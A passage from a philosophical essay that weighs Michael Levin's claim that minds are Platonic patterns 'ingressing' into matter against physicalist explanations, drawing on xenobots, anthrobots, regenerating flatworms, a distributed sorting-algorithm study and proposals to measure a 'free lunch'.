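The same difficulty affects Levin's answer to critics of dualism, who have long asked how a non-physical mind could move a body. He replies that mathematics has always influenced physics in this way, so there is no new mystery. But the fact that 17 is prime doesn't supply energy or change any chair's path. If a mind were related to its brain in the same way, a neuroscientist could in principle account for every movement of the body without mentioning the mind.

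### Frog cells and sorting programs

Levin's laboratory evidence is more interesting than the argument from mathematics. *Ingressing Minds* points to systems with surprising abilities that evolution never selected for, and suggests that these systems have an additional input.

One example is xenobots, which Levin and his colleagues make from the cells of frog embryos. The cells form small clumps that swim around a dish. When the researchers scatter loose frog cells in the dish, the clumps push them into piles, and some of the piles develop into new swimming clumps. Levin calls this kinematic replication. Xenobots also switch on genes that are not normally active in those cells. Anthrobots form from human airway cells, and Levin reports that they show four types of behaviour. In one experiment, anthrobots placed on a scratched layer of nerve cells helped the cells grow back across the scratch.

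Ordinary biology explains much of this. Airway cells have beating hairs that sweep mucus along, and the skin of a frog embryo has similar ones. When a clump of these cells floats freely, the beating hairs propel it through the fluid. A clump that swims through loose, sticky cells will push them into piles. Xenobots have no xenobot ancestors, but their cells descend from cells that evolution selected for sticking together, beating their hairs and repairing wounds.

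This doesn't explain in advance why anthrobots should have four types of behaviour, or predict which genes a xenobot will switch on. Levin is right that calling such things "emergent" doesn't explain them. But being unable to predict them is weak evidence of an additional input. Meteorologists can't say in March whether it will rain on a particular day in June, but they don't conclude that some of the weather comes from outside the physical world.

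Levin's work on flatworms shows how evidence against a genetic explanation can still favour a physical one. His team briefly disrupted the electrical connections between the cells of worm fragments, and some fragments regrew with a head at each end. When the researchers later cut these two-headed worms in plain water, the pieces regrew two heads again, although their DNA had not changed. The worm must store some information about its shape outside its genes. Since the researchers changed that information with an electrical disturbance, the physical state of the cells is the obvious place to look for it.

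He also looks for ingression in very simple programs. In 2024 he published, with Zhang and Goldstein, a study of sorting algorithms in which each number in a list followed its own rule for changing places, without a central controller. When some numbers were stuck, the others kept sorting around them, sometimes making the list less ordered for a while. When the numbers followed different rules, those with the same rule clustered partway through the sort, though no rule specified clustering.

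The rules and the starting order fixed every swap, so a person could reproduce the bunching by hand, even though nobody had written it into the program. Runners with different speeds also separate into a fast group and a slow group without looking for one another. If the bunching counts as ingression, then ingression is compatible with a complete account that doesn't mention a Platonic space.

### Constraints, changing forms and useful mistakes

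*Constraint, Not Ingression* (May 2026) makes a similar objection. It argues that physical constraints acting on different materials can explain all of Levin's evidence, and that mathematics describes the world very well but has no causal force. On this view, the same form appearing in unrelated systems is a sign that they share a constraint. The paper draws a parallel with the linguist Roman Jakobson's work on sound patterns common to many languages. Unrelated languages might well share sounds because their speakers have similar mouths and ears.

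In his talk, Levin says that physics studies things that the patterns constrain, while biology studies things that exploit the patterns and can do more because of them. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because constraints often make new things possible. A laser, for example, depends on the limits that two facing mirrors place on how light can travel between them.

*The Return of Form in Biology* (2025) is sympathetic to Levin and agrees that form is real, but it warns against "a rigid Platonism" in which perfect, unchanging originals impose themselves on matter. Levin says he doesn't believe in such originals. In his view, the patterns may change, and may act within their own space while also acting through bodies.

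Patterns that learn would be more like minds and less like numbers. A person who burns her hand on a stove learns to avoid it. If she is a pattern in the Platonic space, either the stove has changed the pattern, so the physical world also influences the patterns, or only her body has changed. The argument from mathematics depended on facts that nothing physical could alter, so it can't support patterns that learn. But two-way influence would help with Benacerraf's problem of how anyone could know about abstract objects, because the objects would leave traces.

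Levin defends his approach mainly by its results. He says that treating cells as if they had goals and memories has led his group to new methods in regenerative medicine. That supports studying cells this way, but it doesn't show that the goals come from another space. Johannes Kepler spent years trying to fit the planets' orbits to the five Platonic solids, and his belief that they fit helped lead him to the laws of planetary motion, although the solids have nothing to do with the orbits. A physicalist can also look for order among surprising biological forms, as chemists arranged the elements in a table before anyone knew about electrons.

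### Measuring the free lunch

Levin's most testable idea is that an interface gives its builders more than they put into it. He calls this surplus a "free lunch", and his group is trying to measure it by comparing the physical effort that goes into a system with the form and function that come out. He suspects that some of the surplus is free computation.

The result will depend on how the group counts effort. A programmer can write a few lines of code that print a trillion digits of pi, but the computer still has to carry out every step and use electricity for each one. If the group counts only the programmer's effort, many simple systems would show a surplus, as a physicalist would expect.

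A surplus by the second measure would be remarkable, but the bunching in the sorting experiment is not one. Ten different numbers can appear in 3,628,800 possible orders, and each comparison of two numbers can guarantee at best to halve the number of orders still possible. Any method that sorts ten numbers only by comparing pairs therefore needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. If an array of cells could sort every list of ten numbers with only ten comparisons, and researchers had ruled out any hidden source of information, physicalists would need to explain how.

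A simulation would be a less useful test. Suppose engineers simulated an anthrobot using known chemistry alone, and it showed the same four types of behaviour. A physicalist would take this as evidence that chemistry was enough to explain the behaviour. Levin could reply that the computer is an interface too, and that the same patterns came through it.

Levin and Nesov both describe people who build machines as letting minds in rather than making them. Levin writes that we don't make consciousness but "facilitate it into the physical world", and Nesov compared building language models to giving consent. But Levin also claims that the pattern influences matter and contributes abilities beyond those the builders worked for, while Nesov claims only that the machine and the mind depend on the same computation. If a machine behaved exactly as its physics predicts, Levin's pattern would have nothing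 to add, but Nesov's claim would be unaffected.
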